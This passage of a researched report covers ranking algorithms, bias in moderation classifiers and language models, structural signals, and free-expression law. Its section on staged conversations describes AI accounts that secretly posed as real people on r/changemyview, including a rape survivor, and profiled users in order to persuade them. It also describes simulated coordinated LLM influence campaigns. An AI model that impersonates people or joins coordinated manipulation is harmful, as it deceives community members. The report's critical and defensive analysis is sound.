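Brady and colleagues found no significant difference between the two ranked feeds in how often people liked, shared or commented on toxic, moral or political posts. Such engagement was so rare that the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. For most kinds of content, the data rule out only very large changes, such as a fall of more than 50% to 70% or an increase of more than 100% to 175%. The experiment could easily have missed a one-third drop in engagement with political posts. The measure also combined likes with comments,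 so it reveals little about how people talked to one another.

### Five algorithms on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer experiment, with 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants used a browser extension that intercepted the top 30 to 50 items whenever Facebook, Reddit or X loaded a feed. The extension sent these items to a server that could reorder them, remove some or add others. Some participants kept the platforms' usual ranking, and the rest each had one of five new algorithms, with about 1,400 people per algorithm.

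Two of the algorithms used bridging classifiers, which score text for qualities thought to help people talk across divides, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Jigsaw added these classifiers to Perspective as an experiment. The first algorithm, Uprank Bridging, averaged each post's scores for these qualities and moved high-scoring posts up. The second also averaged the scores for negative qualities, such as insults, moral outrage and attacks on someone's identity, and subtracted that average from the first.

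Subtracting the average for the negative qualities can reverse the order of two comments. Suppose a heartfelt but insulting comment averages 0.5 for the bridging qualities and 0.4 for the negative ones, while a drier, more polite comment averages 0.4 and 0.1. The first algorithm would rank the heartfelt comment higher (0.5 against 0.4), but the second would rank the polite one higher (0.3 against 0.1).

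The other three algorithms didn't use Jigsaw's classifiers. All five chose or ranked posts by their content, and none used who replied to whom.

| Algorithm | What it did | Change in polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with bridging qualities | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
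| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced civic posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

Diverse Approval is also a form of bridging, but it relied on a language model's predictions of what each party would like. A site with enough votes could instead look for posts that people on both sides had upvoted, which would depend less on how the posts were worded.

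Polarization here means affective polarization, or how much people like their own party and dislike the other. Across the five algorithms combined, the main index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, because they felt a little warmer towards the other side and a little cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average rise of 0.6 points a year in the United States over recent decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of that rise.

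The result for polarization is statistically significant only at the 5% level, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If none of the ten had changed and they were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result at that level. All five algorithms moved polarization in the same direction, which is more convincing. But the experiment was too small to tell which worked best, so a larger effect for Add News than for Diverse Approval, for instance, could be due to chance.

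People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The researchers don't know why the sites differed. Reports of positive experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. People may find added political news unpleasant, or the new posts may have displaced ones they valued. The algorithm that moved bridging posts up and toxic posts down had no significant effect on these reports, which makes it the more attractive of the two algorithms that reduced polarization.

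General trust in other people also rose slightly. The experiment found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Jigsaw partly funded the tests of the two algorithms that used its classifiers, and some of the paper's authors work there. Once Perspective closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to run those two algorithms as the researchers built them.

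### Does it matter how the algorithm chooses?

In an earlier experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 campaign, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*. Their browser extension used a large language model to find the most hostile political posts and changed how prominently they appeared, without deleting any. According to Stray and colleagues, showing people less of this material for ten days improved the same 100-point measure by 2.1 points. The two studies found effects of similar size using different methods, so a small effect on polarization is probably real.

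Several experiments that changed people's feeds without regard to the wording of posts did not have this effect. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta gave some people on Facebook or Instagram a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, or showed them less from sources that shared their politics. None of these changes detectably affected polarization. A more recent experiment that switched people between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds had mixed results for political opinions but also found no change in affective polarization.

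The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the earlier experiments failed because they tested different algorithms. If so, this counts somewhat against ranking by structure alone, because who posted something or how it spread may be a poor guide to whether it is an attack. But the Meta experiments didn't use reply patterns, and they measured attitudes to political parties, which a reply-based ranking might not be meant to change. So far, text-based ranking has some experimental support, and ranking by reply patterns has hardly been tried.

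### From feeds to comment sections

Experiments with news comments come closer to what a moderator could do. In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024), Saltz, Jalan and Acosta showed US news readers mock comment sections with comments in different orders. Under a political opinion piece, putting constructive or curious comments first made the discussion seem more respectful, trustworthy and interesting. The effects differed under an article about dining. Readers only looked at prototypes, so the study measured first impressions and not what people would write. A good first impression could still matter, because Naab and colleagues found that respectful comments tend to get respectful replies.

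The two bridging algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reordered real comments as well as posts. The reported results don't separate the effects of reordering comments and reordering posts, so the benefit could have come entirely from the posts. They also combine Reddit, the most forum-like of the three platforms, with Facebook and X.

An algorithm has far more posts to choose from in a feed than in a thread. Brady and colleagues collected about 20 million posts over the eight weeks and could leave nearly all of them out of any one person's feed. If someone reads all 30 comments in a thread, reordering changes only which ones they see first. A reviewer of the study made the same point about small pools of posts. Reordering should therefore matter most in threads with hundreds of comments, where few people read to the end.

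Comments also depend on one another, which posts in a feed usually don't. In the earlier baking thread, ranking A's answers separately could put "Try 200 degrees" above the question about the oven. Software can avoid this by ranking only the comments that answer the post directly and keeping each branch together. But then an insult deep inside an excellent branch moves up with it, and a helpful answer under a rude question moves down.

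The benefit of a new feed also depends on which feed it is compared with. The Bluesky experiment found that the chronological feed came closest to the site's real mix of posts. The diversified feed still showed too much moral and emotional content, though less than the engagement-based feed. Much of its benefit came from undoing part of the distortion that engagement ranking had caused. A small forum that already lists comments chronologically has no such distortion and might gain very little. A site that puts the most upvoted comments first has more reason to try a different order.

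These experiments also mostly measured effects on readers. Participants wrote 1.2 million posts and comments during the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which could show whether people became more civil, but the team hadn't analysed the text when it announced the results. Even a clear answer would cover only one side of each conversation, because participants who saw a calmer feed were still talking to people whose feeds hadn't changed.

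This is why no one knows what would happen if a site changed the ranking for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects, partly because less polarized people share less polarizing material, and partly because politicians and journalists would adapt to the new ranking. The researchers also couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. These arguments are reasonable, but they are predictions. The effects could instead shrink if the most active members felt unwelcome and left, because the site would lose their useful posts.

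A forum could get a more direct answer by randomly assigning each thread, rather than each reader, to one of two rankings. Everybody in a thread would see the same order, so a change in one person's behaviour could affect the others, as it would if the site adopted the ranking permanently. Researchers could then compare how hostile and how helpful the replies were under the two rankings. Matias also assigned threads at random to test the notices in r/science. To see whether regular writers changed their habits over several months, researchers would have to assign whole communities at random, which would take the cooperation of a large site such as Reddit.

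## Who is wrongly flagged, and can the signals be faked?

Any system that flags, hides or ranks comments makes mistakes, and these affect some groups more than others. Researchers have measured this disparity many times for text classifiers, but most claims about it for systems that use conversation structure still rest on argument rather than measurement.

### Dialect bias in text classifiers

The best-known findings come from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of acceptable tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white Americans. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. Perspective behaved similarly, giving "I saw him yesterday"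 a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 0.95.

Part of the bias came from the annotators who labelled the tweets. Those who had no information about a writer's dialect judged that 42.5% of a sample of tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1% among those who saw the likely dialect. The false-positive rates above may therefore be too low, because flagging a harmless tweet counted as correct if annotators had labelled it offensive.

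Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same tendency in classifiers trained on five datasets. One classifier labeled 17.3% of tweets in language associated with Black Americans as offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets in language associated with white Americans. The tweets had no human labels, so some of the gap could have reflected a real difference in how often they were offensive. Comparing only tweets that contained the same word usually narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

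Newer systems still have trouble with dialect. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a popular open classifier scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which developers use to train language models towards answers that people prefer. The reward models matched human preferences about 4% less often for texts in African American English, so some bias may enter a language model before any moderator uses it. But *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, White and colleagues, 2026) tested disinformation detectors on 50 English dialects and found that some multilingual models coped well.

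### Language models as moderators

The mistakes commercial moderation services make vary greatly with the kind of text. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five services with more than five million queries in 2024. On a collection of subtle, mostly computer-generated hate speech, Perspective, one of the five, wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the acceptable texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. On short, explicit posts, it wrongly flagged 42.3% of the acceptable texts and missed 20.6% of the hateful ones.

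Some of the errors depended on which group a text mentioned. Google's text moderation service, which is separate from Perspective, flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic. Hartmann and colleagues also swapped the group named in otherwise identical sentences, and words for LGBTQ people raised the scores most consistently, at all five services.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used a similar swap to test four recent Chinese language models. They filled 421 sentence templates with each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. The models averaged 95% to 97% accuracy across hateful and harmless sentences on the full test suite. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash had a gap of 4.4 points. The models' written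 explanations often described hostility to women as personal dislike. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly covered sex didn't significantly reduce the gap.

False positives also differed between groups, and much of the difference came from the test itself. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the same sentences were used for each group, the excess fell to 3.6 points. Most of the model's errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups.

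The language a post is written in can matter more than the group it mentions. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful statements without slurs or swearing and on harmless ones that resemble hate speech. The table shows results for two of the language models, both designed for safety checks.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
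|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Hindi speakers get the least protection from both models, which miss far more of the hate in Hindi even though they wrongly flag harmless Hindi posts least often. The harmless examples were deliberately difficult, so ordinary posts would produce fewer false positives. Both models were built to check requests to chatbots. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems.

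More human moderators could make up for some of this, but the number needed also varies by language. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to hateful tweets in German, and that Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a similar result.

### Posts without an agreed answer

Measuring error rates requires knowing the right answer, but even members of a targeted group may disagree about reclaimed slurs, which they use among themselves with pride or affection. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities label posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. Agreement was very low (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.06 and 0.21). The annotators came from networks for AI researchers, so they don't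 represent their communities as a whole, but this shared background makes their disagreement more striking.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) then compared the labels from eight language models and moderation systems with the majority label for each of the 300 posts. Agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to weak (a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30). About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so labeling every post as reclaimed would have been about 59% accurate. Only two systems were more accurate than that, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use.

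WildGuard, a system designed to check requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. ShieldGemma improved when its instructions permitted reclaimed language, but mainly because it became more lenient overall. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The models tested were fairly old, and newer ones may do better. However, they would still often lack information about whether the writer belonged to the group, which the annotators whose labels Chance and Chang used had to assume.

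### Does ignoring the words remove the bias?

A program that only counts replies gives the same result in every dialect, which removes the most direct cause of these errors. But the labels used to train it can reintroduce bias. Saveski and colleagues, for example, trained their structural models to predict Perspective's ratings.

Suppose 5% of comments are toxic in each of two communities. A text classifier catches all of these, but also flags 20% of the acceptable comments in the first community and 5% in the second. It therefore labels 24% of comments as toxic in the first community and about 10% in the second. If people in the first community also tend to reply faster, a structural model trained on these labels will learn to associate fast replies with toxicity. It will then penalise the first community's habits, even though its input includes none of the community's dialect.

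Even with accurate labels, the signals can wrongly flag newcomers, who have few ties to anyone and no history of returned replies. In the Twitter study, Saveski and colleagues found that 45% of users in the news collection and 39% in the election collection posted only once. A ranking that favours established relationships would put many of these people near the bottom, however polite they were.

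People who write to strangers can be mistaken for trolls, although most replies from strangers in the Twitter study weren't toxic. In a help forum, the best volunteers mostly answer strangers.

Judging people by their connections is no safer, because users who had posted a toxic tweet were only slightly more likely than chance to follow others who had. The coefficient was about 0.15 in the news collection, and 1 would mean that people follow only users like themselves. Twitter's filter hid 600,000 accounts partly because of how their followers behaved. Lively arguments can also be wrongly flagged, because controversial threads, like hostile ones, run deep and contain replies between strangers.

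### Fifty attackers and one target

Suppose A posts a photo of a collapsed loaf on the baking forum, and 50 strangers each reply with one insult. A answers 20 of them. Of the thread's 70 comments, A wrote 29% and each attacker wrote 1.4%. A rule against dominating a thread that flags anyone who writes more than a fifth of the comments would flag only A.

Reciprocity makes the thread look healthy. The reply graph has 50 arrows to A and 20 from A. Of these 70 arrows, 40 are matched by an arrow in the opposite direction, so *r* is 0.57, higher than the 0.5 for the friendly thread about oven temperatures.

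Discourse shows a prompt to users who dominate a topic, but not to the person who started it. That exemption would protect A here. It wouldn't help if the fifty strangers had attacked a comment A made in somebody else's thread. Other signals could correct the mistake, but each has a drawback.

| Added signal | What it shows here | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Replies received | Fifty people answered A, and nobody else got more than one reply | A popular expert answering questions has the same pattern, and so does a troll who provokes fifty people |
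| Follow graph | None of the fifty follows A | The site has to collect and keep data on relationships, and newcomers look suspicious |
| Arrival | Most of the fifty are new to the forum and came within an hour | The site has to track visitors, and a friendly crowd looks the same |
| Wording | Most of the fifty comments are insults | The biases of text classifiers return |
| Human review | A moderator can recognise the attack | It takes time, and the attack may be over by then |

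The first signal could be the ratio of comments written to replies received. A wrote 20 comments and received 50 replies, a ratio of 0.4. Someone who wrote 20 comments and received only five replies would have a ratio of 4, which better fits dominating a thread. But each angry reply a troll provokes lowers the troll's ratio, making the troll look more like a victim.

Wording would best distinguish A from the attackers, even with a mediocre classifier, because its errors partly average out over many comments. Suppose it catches 60% of insults and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable comments. It would flag about 30 of the attackers' 50 comments and 2 of A's 20, which leaves little doubt about who is attacking whom. But if A writes in African American English and the classifier has the 46.3% false-positive rate from 2019, it would flag about 9 of A's 20 comments, making A look almost as hostile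 as the attackers.

Even after a correct diagnosis, a site must decide what to do. Saveski and colleagues suggest that it could down-rank the opening post of a conversation that seems likely to become very toxic. Fewer attackers would then find A, but fewer friendly people would too, and A's post would become less visible because of what others did. Prominent people would probably be affected more often, since in the Twitter data people with many more followers than the person replying tended to attract more toxic replies. Temporarily limiting replies from strangers would keep A's post visible but shut out some people who wanted to help.

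### Is structure blind to viewpoint?

A rule based on reply counts can put the less popular side at a disadvantage, even though a reply count contains no opinions. The common defence that structural rules treat everyone alike, whatever their opinions, is therefore correct only in a narrow sense. Twitter made a similar argument to Congress for judging behaviour instead of content.

A hypothetical thread has 90 people on one side of an argument and 10 on the other. Everyone writes one comment to somebody on the opposite side, then answers half of the replies they receive. All 100 are equally polite.

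On average, each person in the minority receives nine replies, answers 4.5 of them, and writes 5.5 comments in total. Each person in the majority receives about 0.1 replies and writes just under 1.1 comments. The thread has 150 comments, so a typical member of the minority wrote 3.7% of them and a typical member of the majority 0.7%. A rule that flagged anyone above 3% would flag most or all of the minority and nobody else.

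If the two sides swapped opinions, the rule would flag the same ten people, so it isn't biased towards either opinion. It does favour whichever side has more supporters in the thread. On a forum where the same side is usually outnumbered, the effect would be much like bias against that side's views.

A site could test whether its software wrongly flags some groups more often by having people review a sample of threads without knowing which accounts had been flagged. It would then compare the false-positive rates for those in the majority and the minority, or for newcomers and regulars. Sabadin and colleagues calculated how many cases such a comparison needs. If the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rate 10 points higher in one group. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 800 per group.

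Smaller samples can produce alarming gaps between groups by chance. If ten groups of 100 cases each all had a true error rate of 10%, the highest and lowest measured error rates would still differ by about nine percentage points on average. The site would also need to know who belongs to which group, which means collecting sensitive information if the groups are defined by dialect, disability or political opinion.

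None of the audits described here tested a reply-based rule in this way. The Twitter study measured how often strangers' replies are toxic, and Twitter's error showed that judging accounts by their followers can go wrong on a large scale. The claims that reply-based rules would penalise dissenters, newcomers or victims of a pile-on, and that they would be fairer than text classifiers, rest on reasoning and invented examples like these.

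### Staged conversations and AI accounts

Some errors are honest mistakes, but others arise because people adapt to whatever a site rewards. X, for example, gives a reply between people who follow each other far more weight than a like. When returned replies increase visibility, anyone who controls several accounts has a reason to make them reply to one another. A site can't distinguish these staged exchanges from conversations between friends by reciprocity alone.

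AI makes it easier to produce conversation that people believe is real. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit debating community used in much of the research on derailment, disclosed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly run an experiment there. Over several months, they had used AI-controlled accounts to post more than 1,700 comments, although the community's rules forbade undisclosed AI. Some accounts posed as people such as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another language model first guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts.

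Users of r/changemyview award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. In a draft of their results, the Zurich researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. They also reported that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote the comments. The community's moderators objected that nobody had consented, Reddit condemned the experiment, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

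The experiment weakens the case for treating reciprocity as a sign of authenticity. An AI account that writes persuasively can get replies from real people, so it doesn't need a second fake account to answer it. However, the experiment tested persuasion, so it doesn't show how well AI accounts can stage a whole discussion.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network in which some AI agents ran an influence campaign and others acted as ordinary users. As the campaign's agents got more ways to work as a team, they replied to one another more, formed denser clusters and spread similar messages at similar times. Telling the agents only who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as letting them discuss and vote on a plan. A ranking that rewarded reciprocity would have promoted these agents,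 at least until someone noticed the pattern.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that large groups of such accounts could give the false impression that many independent people agree. Each account could keep a consistent personality and adapt to the community it joins. They are warning about what could happen, and neither their paper nor the simulation can show how often it happens on real forums.

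### Using structure to expose coordination

The same simulation suggests a defence, because fake accounts that work together have to coordinate, and coordination can leave traces in timing and connections even if every message reads well. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021) linked Twitter accounts that behaved in unusually similar ways, such as sharing the same images or reposting the same tweets. They then looked for clusters of linked accounts, which could expose accounts that seemed ordinary on their own.

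A site can also use conversation structure to reduce the reward for staging conversations. If ten accounts all reply to one another, their reply graph has 90 arrows and a reciprocity of 1. A ranking that counted only replies from people outside the group would ignore all 90. But it would also ignore most replies in a bereavement group whose ten members talk mainly among themselves, so the site would need other evidence that the ten accounts weren't genuine.

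Coordination isn't proof of deception. Activists agree to post at the same time, fans share the same pictures, and a teacher may send thirty students to one thread for homework. Software can find such groups, but the timing of their posts doesn't show whether they have misled anyone. Someone running fake accounts can also try to make them look less alike, although a less coordinated campaign may be less effective.

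Judging accounts by their writing is unfair in the same way as text classifiers. Gilbert, the AskHistorians moderator, reports that people accused of being or using AI are often real experts, and one was a famous historian. People who are learning English, especially in former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities are also often accused. Reply patterns don't depend on fluency, so they could be fairer evidence. But someone who uses a translation tool may post several prepared answers at once, and a program that looks for automated timing could wrongly flag them.

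## What does automated moderation mean for free expression?

Automated moderation sometimes silences people who have done nothing wrong, and on a large site even a low error rate can affect millions of posts. But unmoderated abuse also drives people out of conversations. The debate is therefore more about the conditions under which sites should let software act than about whether they should use it. Conversation structure makes those conditions harder to settle, because a site can use it to intervene before anyone has broken a rule.

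### The critics' case

In April 2020, early in the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil-liberties group, asked platforms to keep their new automated moderation transparent, easy to appeal and temporary, but it became permanent. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a two-part essay for EFF, York and McSherry (2026) accept that companies will keep using it. They object mainly that it removes lawful speech on a large scale and that outsiders can't find out how it makes decisions.

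Removing a post can harm people other than the person who posted it. If software deletes a video of a war crime because it resembles extremist propaganda, investigators may lose evidence. EFF quotes a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that nobody can know how much potential evidence is disappearing.

According to EFF, documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, show that the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts it deleted were nonviolent, a precision of 23%. If it had deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts, little Arabic would have been left on Facebook. The figure is also several years old and predates the language models that Meta is now introducing.

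York and McSherry concede that automation can spare human moderators from disturbing material, and that it may become more accurate. Six of their eight recommendations are for companies, which should:

- use software to help human moderators, not replace them
- disclose when and how they use it
- audit it regularly for bias, especially in languages with little training data and in conflict zones
- let users appeal, explain the context and get a prompt decision from a person
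- publish assessments of how their moderation affects human rights
- hold outside contractors to the same principles.

The other two are for governments, which should neither require automated moderation nor dictate designs that favour or disfavour particular expression. *Automation in Moderation* also argues against requiring it, because such laws expand platforms' power over speech instead of limiting it.

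EFF also wants companies to adopt the Santa Clara Principles, a set of international moderation standards. They say a company should use automation to identify or remove content only when it has "sufficiently high confidence" in the automation's accuracy, even if people review the results. The principles don't define "sufficiently high". A strict reading could rule out using a derailment forecast just to decide which threads a moderator reads first, since most of its alerts would probably be wrong. That seems too strict, because an alert doesn't affect a writer until someone acts on it.

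### The defenders' case

Defenders of moderation reply that abuse silences people too. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* describes what happened after Elon Musk took over X in 2022 and the company cut much of its safety staff. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that use of derogatory terms for gay men then rose by 58% and for transgender people by 62%. X also reinstated suspended accounts, so the staff cuts may not be the only cause.

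This is better evidence for moderation than for automation, and APC uses it to warn against replacing Meta's staff with AI. Counts of slurs also can't show how many people stopped posting. The Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues comes closer, since people who never commented tended to see the discussions as more toxic, but they may have had other reasons for not commenting.

A second defence is that down-ranking is milder than removal. Readers can still find the post, its writer can keep talking, and the site can easily undo a mistake. However, a writer is less likely to notice down-ranking than removal, and may assume that nobody found the post interesting.

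A site may also use a measure more widely because it seems mild. Suppose a forum wrongly removes 10 comments that would each have had 200 readers, for a loss of 2,000 readings. If it instead down-ranks 100 acceptable comments and each loses half of its 200 readers, the loss is 10,000 readings.

Not all down-ranking is censorship, because every ordered list puts some posts below others. A 2021 Florida law banned "shadow banning" and prioritisation algorithms for posts by or about political candidates. Judge Robert Hinkle wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026) that compliance was "literally impossible", since any post must be more or less prominent than another. Users have a stronger complaint when a site singles out certain people or posts for a lower place without telling those affected.

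Defenders also argue that a community may set its own terms. This is persuasive for AskHistorians, because users can post their jokes elsewhere if its moderators delete them. It is less persuasive for a site that most of someone's friends, customers or voters use, because that person would lose much more by leaving.

In practice, platforms' own terms matter more than the law. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' terms rather than rules against illegal content. Some of that content was probably also illegal, because when a post breaks both the law and their terms, several platforms record only the breach of terms.

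### Meta hands more decisions to AI

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use newer AI systems for more of its content enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to deploy the systems only once they consistently did better than its current methods. People would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Meta said that in early tests the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

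Meta has automated moderation quickly. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have replaced roughly half of human review requests. Meta wants to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that, according to informants, the company was doing this mainly to help pay for its AI investments, which Meta denies.

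In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's content moderation was "really a mess" (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They said the AI often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down acceptable posts. Some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and users had more trouble getting mistakes fixed.

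Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations, and that users could appeal. Both figures had already appeared in an earlier report by The Decoder, so they were not new information in response to the employees' complaints. Meta's statement didn't include the number of mistakes or a breakdown by language.

Both sides could be right. Suppose human reviewers made 900 mistakes in widely spoken languages and 100 in less common ones, while the AI made 720 and 150 on the same posts. Total mistakes would fall 13%, from 1,000 to 870, even though mistakes in the less common languages rose by half. The employees may also see an unusual number of failures because failures are the cases that reach them. Outsiders could settle much of this by checking a random sample of decisions in each language.

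### What is special about structural signals

Moderators usually judge what people have already written. A system that forecasts hostility from reply patterns can restrict a thread while everyone in it is still polite. Forecasts based on text can do this too, but the site can then at least cite a heated sentence as its reason. Once a thread is locked, the people in it can't prove that they would have stayed civil.

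Moderation based on structural signals can also penalise people for their connections, as Twitter did in 2018 when it hid accounts because of their followers' behaviour. People who know that their connections affect their visibility may avoid following a controversial relative or joining an unpopular group. *Automation in Moderation* includes the right to associate with others among the freedoms that automated screening threatens.

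People also can't always obey a structural rule. American courts expect laws to give "fair warning" of what they forbid. Hinkle's order quotes an earlier ruling that vague laws lead people to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". This principle limits governments, not forums, but people who don't understand a forum's rules may become just as cautious. Structural signals differ greatly in how easily people can understand and follow them.

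| Signal | Could a site state it as a clear rule? | Can the person control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Four comments in a row | Yes | Yes |
| A person's share of a thread's comments | Yes | Partly, since it depends on how much others write |
| The share of a person's comments that get a reply | Yes | Mostly not |
| How a person's followers behave | Only vaguely | No |
| A forecast that combines thousands of signals | No | Hardly |

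The rule "don't post four comments in a row" is easier to obey than "be respectful". The difficulty of obeying an automated moderator's rules therefore comes from complicated models and from signals that other people control, and a site can avoid both.

The main argument for structural rules is that a site can apply them without reading or judging opinions. Anyone who wants to suppress criticism of a politician can add the politician's name to a word filter, but a limit on consecutive comments is much less useful for that purpose. The follow graph doesn't offer the same protection, because a site could use it to find everyone who follows an opposition leader and hide their posts without reading them. Even simple counts can put outnumbered people at a disadvantage, but they are harder to use against a particular opinion.

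### European law: reasons and complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to most platforms since February 2024. Platforms must give a "statement of reasons" when they restrict a post, and the blogger Maynard notes that demoting a post counts as restricting it. The European Commission says the statement must be specific and refer to a law or the site's terms. It must also disclose any use of automation. Users can complain to the platform and take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts.

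Article 27 of the Act also requires platforms to publish the main criteria their recommendation systems use and any options for changing them. The largest platforms must offer at least one option that doesn't profile the user. According to the European Commission's *Two years of the Digital Services Act ensuring safer online spaces* (2026), micro and small enterprises are exempt from the platform rules, but the Commission says elsewhere that the duty to give reasons covers all hosting services.

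These duties may not fully cover structural ranking. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) explains that a platform owes a statement of reasons when it restricts content for being illegal or for breaching its terms. Suppose a site ranks replies from strangers lower because its formula favours familiar people. The site hasn't accused anyone of a breach, so it could argue that this is ordinary ranking and that it owes the strangers no individual explanation. They could still read the general criteria, but they couldn't learn from them what had happened to a particular reply.

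Platforms also file their statements in a public database, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In September 2026, it contained 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, of which 43% recorded a fully automated decision. Many of the statements concern products on online marketplaces, so the percentage doesn't describe conversation alone, and it also depends on how platforms fill in the form. Trujillo and colleagues examined 630 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025, and found large contradictions.

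| Platform | Statements filed | Automation recorded in the statements | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184 million | None fully automated | Its own report describes extensive automation |
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | Its own report gives a fairly similar picture |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partly automated | Its own report describes mostly full automation |
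| X | 0.2 million | Almost no automation | Nearly all decisions came on the day of the post |

X also reported taking 20.9 million actions under its own terms, but filed no statements for them in the database.

At Facebook's scale, even a low error rate can mean millions of mistakes. Facebook reported taking 172 million actions on its own initiative under its terms in those six months, and a precision of 96% for its automated systems. If that precision applied to all these actions, about 6.9 million would have been mistakes. Many would have affected accounts rather than individual posts, since more than three-quarters of Meta's statements concern accounts.

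### American law: curation as expression

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts what governments can do about speech. It doesn't require a private forum to carry anyone's posts, and it can protect the forum's choices from the government. The Florida law and a similar one in Texas tested how far that protection goes. The Texas law barred sites with at least 50 million monthly users from moderating by viewpoint, according to FIRE's *Moody v. NetChoice*.

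In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside the appeal rulings on Florida's and Texas's social media laws and ordered a new review. JURIST's *Supreme Court orders new review of Florida, Texas social media laws* (2024) explains that the Court made no final decision on whether the laws were constitutional. But the majority wrote that platforms make "expressive choices" when they use their own standards to select and order posts, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. EFF, though critical of automated moderation, had also argued that the Constitution protects a platform's decision to deprioritise posts.

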